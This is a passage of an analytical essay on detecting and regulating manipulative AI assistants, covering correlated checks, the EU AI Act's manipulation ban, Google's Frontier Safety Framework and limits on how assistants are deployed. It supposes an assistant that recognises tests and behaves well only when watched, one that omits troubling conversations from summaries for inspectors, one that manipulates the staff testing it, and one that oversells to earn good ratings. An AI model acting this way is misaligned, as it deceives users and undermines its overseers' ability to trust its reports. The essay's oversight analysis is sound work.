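The most obvious reason several checks could fail together is that the assistant recognises when it is being tested. It could then behave well in the experiment on its aims, the count of its cues and a laboratory study of its effects. Recognising tests wouldn't help it in a review of the reward formula or in measurements in ordinary use, so checks at different stages protect against this failure better than three tests in the same laboratory.

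A developer may also use the same model to score answers during training, search conversations for manipulative cues and check the assistant's reasoning. If that model can't detect accurate but one-sided advice, all three checks will fail to catch it. Akbulut and colleagues tested their AI judge by comparing its verdicts on 499 responses with 5,401 annotations by crowd-workers, and with others by experts and their own team. They reported cue rates only for public policy, the subject on which they had validated the judge. Every developer who relies on such a judge should do something similar, although human annotators may overlook the same subtle slant.

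Inspectors may depend on the AI system they are examining. A company's safety staff might ask it to write test questions, summarise thousands of conversations and draft the release report. Even without lying, it could leave troubling conversations out of its summary, and the staff checking incentives, intent and effects could then all rely on the same incomplete evidence. The risk grows as the system becomes more persuasive, because staff may also ask it whether their remaining doubts are justified.

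Ordinary commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues warn that executives may withhold funding from research that threatens profits, and one budget cut could weaken every check at once.

A company can look for weaknesses its checks share by planting manipulative conversations and recording which checks miss each one. If three checks were independent, about 3 of 100 planted conversations would get past all of them. If they shared the 20% blind spot, about 20 would, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the test can reveal only weaknesses that the planted conversations exploit.

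Varying the type of study also helps, because an audit of real use and a simulation probably share fewer weaknesses than two simulations do. Carroll and colleagues describe four types, depending on whether the system and the users are real or simulated. Studying real people on a deployed system gives the most realistic results but requires the company's permission. Using simulated users on a deployed system raises fewer ethical problems but may breach the platform's terms. Laboratory studies expose real people to possible manipulation by a simulated system. Simulating both the system and the users avoids this but is less realistic.

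### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act is the most important legal attempt to combine these criteria. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published that same month, officials divide the ban into four conditions:

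1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

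All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. So the ban mostly works like the narrow definition, except that either an objective or an effect can satisfy one of its conditions.

Letting a regulator prove either the objective or the effect helps it less than one might expect. Suppose an authority investigates a case in which every condition holds, and has a 70% chance of proving each of the technique, the distorting effect and the significant harm. If these chances are independent, it will prove its case 34.3% of the time. If it can prove either the objective or the effect, again with a 70% chance for each, this rises to 44.6%. Even then, it has to connect the technique to a changed decision and to harm, which are both effects.

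The European Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly than as a requirement to prove human intent. The word covers techniques that are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, or that objectively aim to do so. Neither the company nor the system has to intend harm. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on how a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone wanting it to. On this reading, the assistant with the slanted habit could fall under the ban.

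Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, but only if the company took appropriate precautions wherever significant harm was reasonably likely. This is a sensible way to handle accidents, because a company that may later need to show what it did to prevent them has a reason to test its assistant.

The ban targets incentives only indirectly. The Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a reward that favours overselling isn't itself an offence. But the Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to manipulate people in prohibited ways. For a chatbot, it suggests measures such as safe design, technical safeguards, user control and restrictions on use.

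The guidelines don't bind the courts. The European Commission's announcement of them, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The guidelines also recommend reading the prohibitions narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

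National authorities enforce the ban case by case, on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this supervision as highly fragmented and decentralised. Complaints are also a poor way to find skilful manipulation, since a householder who is happy with her decision has no reason to complain.

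A superhumanly persuasive assistant that relied on accurate, well-chosen facts would test every part of the ban, though the technique might not be the hardest part to prove. The Commission counts misleading information as deception even if it isn't false, and its examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice the rest. Dwelling on mild-weather costs to keep the householder from thinking about winter might qualify.

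Proving the effect would be harder, because the authority would have to know what she would otherwise have decided. It would also have to show significant harm, and one poor choice of heat pump may not qualify. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society, as they would with a slight slant in a million conversations.

Slow influence is another gap in the Act. Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that accumulate over time, but doubts that it will prevent harms caused by months of conversation with a chatbot. He also cites evidence that labelling a system as AI can deepen people's trust in it. Franklin and colleagues had urged lawmakers to protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system might change what people want long before they act on it, but the final text refers only to behaviour.

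Akbulut and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. Its main target is therefore effects, so anyone applying it to a superhumanly persuasive model would need a baseline that the model hadn't already shifted.

### Google's release threshold

Companies can act earlier than a court because they decide whether to release a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

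Google targets effects, which it measures as a capability before release. It doesn't ask whether training rewarded manipulation or whether the model aims at it, because the threshold is about people misusing the model to do harm. Tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. If a model reaches it, Google requires safeguards and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body reviews the safety case before any external release.

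This procedure is more likely than Article 5 to catch a superhumanly persuasive system in time, because it can start before anyone is harmed. But several of its provisions would work less well against such a system.

- **Baseline:** Google counts harm as additional if it exceeds what would happen without generative AI. It gets harder to estimate what people would believe in such a world as fewer of them live in one.
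- **Other companies' models:** When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can take into account that similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. If every company reasoned this way, each could find its own contribution small while the total kept growing.
- **Staff:** The safeguards against misuse are required only for external release. A separate part of the framework covers high-risk internal use, but it begins with models that might evade oversight and undermine human control. A persuasive model without those abilities could still influence the employees who are testing it.
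- **Social defences:** Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of the model, partly because it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. Those defences depend on people's judgment, which is what such a model would be good at changing.

An assistant that oversells because of its ratings fits the framework badly, since there is no malicious user and the harm to each customer is small. This is partly because the framework covers only severe risks, and Google has other safety policies for less severe ones.

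### Responsibility and useful advice

Adding checks can make each one worse if the people running them rely on the others. A training team may leave a doubtful reward in place because another team will test the assistant, and the testers may approve it because someone will monitor it after release. If the catch rate of each of these three checks dropped from 70% to 50%, the chance that at least one caught a manipulative conversation would fall from 97.3% to 87.5%, even if the checks failed independently.

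The same thing can happen between companies. An installation firm might build its sales assistant on another company's model. The Commission expects the model's provider to build in safeguards and the firm not to bypass them. This division of duties is reasonable, but a slightly slanted model and slightly pushy instructions may together mislead the householder, and each company may then blame the other. One organisation should therefore answer for how often the whole system fails, as well as for its own part. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems that behave unpredictably.

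A more serious objection is that combined checks could discourage good advice. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly seek persuasion from educational coaches and weight-loss services. They also count it as part of rational persuasion to give someone with a history of burnout reasons, suited to her circumstances, for taking a break. A check that treats personal advice as a warning sign would penalise such help. If any single warning sign could lead to a fine, a company might avoid trouble by making its assistant give noncommittal answers to every question.

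That would hurt the householder too, because a vague answer that left her at 0.40 would serve her worse than a slightly overenthusiastic one that took her to 0.70. A regulator who counts only cases of manipulation would miss this loss, so tests of a safeguard should also record how often it makes honest advice less useful.

### Limiting the setting instead

Regulators could avoid many of these judgments by limiting where and how persuasive systems operate. Carroll and colleagues mention restricting a system's impact, for example by taking away actions that affect people, as one way to remove its incentive to influence them. An assistant that talks to people can't avoid affecting them, but a regulator could limit its tasks, its memory, the length of its conversations or the number of people it advises.

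| Limit | For the heat pump assistant | What the householder loses | How the limit could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | It explains running costs but may not recommend a purchase | Help in choosing between quotes | A slanted explanation can still sell |
| Memory | It forgets her after each conversation | She has to describe her house again | The company supplies a profile from elsewhere |
| Duration | It stops after 20 minutes a day | Complicated questions take several days | One conversation may be enough |
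| Reach | It may advise at most a tenth of households | A very good assistant helps fewer people | Rival assistants use the same underlying model |

These limits are attractive mainly because an inspector can check most of them from settings and records, without knowing what the assistant intends or what the householder would have believed after a day of study. Training also can't enable the assistant to recover what the company has deleted. A limit on tasks is harder to apply, because an answer about whether a heat pump will save money is both information and sales advice.

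Some evidence suggests that limits would work. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the AI's lead over coached debaters by slowing it down and shortening its messages. Limiting memory may not help much in single conversations, where personal details added little to persuasion, but it could help more over months. El-Sayed and colleagues worry that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. They mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him.

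Limiting an assistant's reach makes it less likely that many people get slanted advice at once. Suppose each assistant has a 10% chance of giving slanted advice. If one assistant serves every household, there is a 10% chance that everyone gets slanted advice. If ten assistants serve a tenth each and err independently, a tenth of households still get slanted advice on average, but the chance that at least half of them do is only about 0.2%. Researchers could also compare households that used different assistants. These benefits largely disappear if all ten assistants use the same model.

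The case against limits is that they restrict honest and manipulative systems equally. An AI tutor that forgets its students can't build on yesterday's lesson. Krook, who is very critical of therapy chatbots, grants that they might benefit people who can't afford traditional mental health care. A strict time limit could cut those people off in the middle of a crisis. So it makes sense to apply limits mainly where mistakes are seriously harmful and the available checks are weak. El-Sayed and colleagues name political, legal and financial advice as especially sensitive, along with the use of AI as an assistant or companion.

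Existing rules allow for this. The Commission lists restrictions on use among the measures it expects of chatbot providers, and Google treats the scale of a release as one factor in its risk. Neither specifies a number of minutes or users, so researchers would have to find suitable limits by experiment. They could randomly assign people to conversations of different lengths, with and without memory, and measure both how far a slanted assistant misleads them and how much an honest one helps. They would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, because a 20-minute limit offers little protection against an assistant that can mislead people in five.
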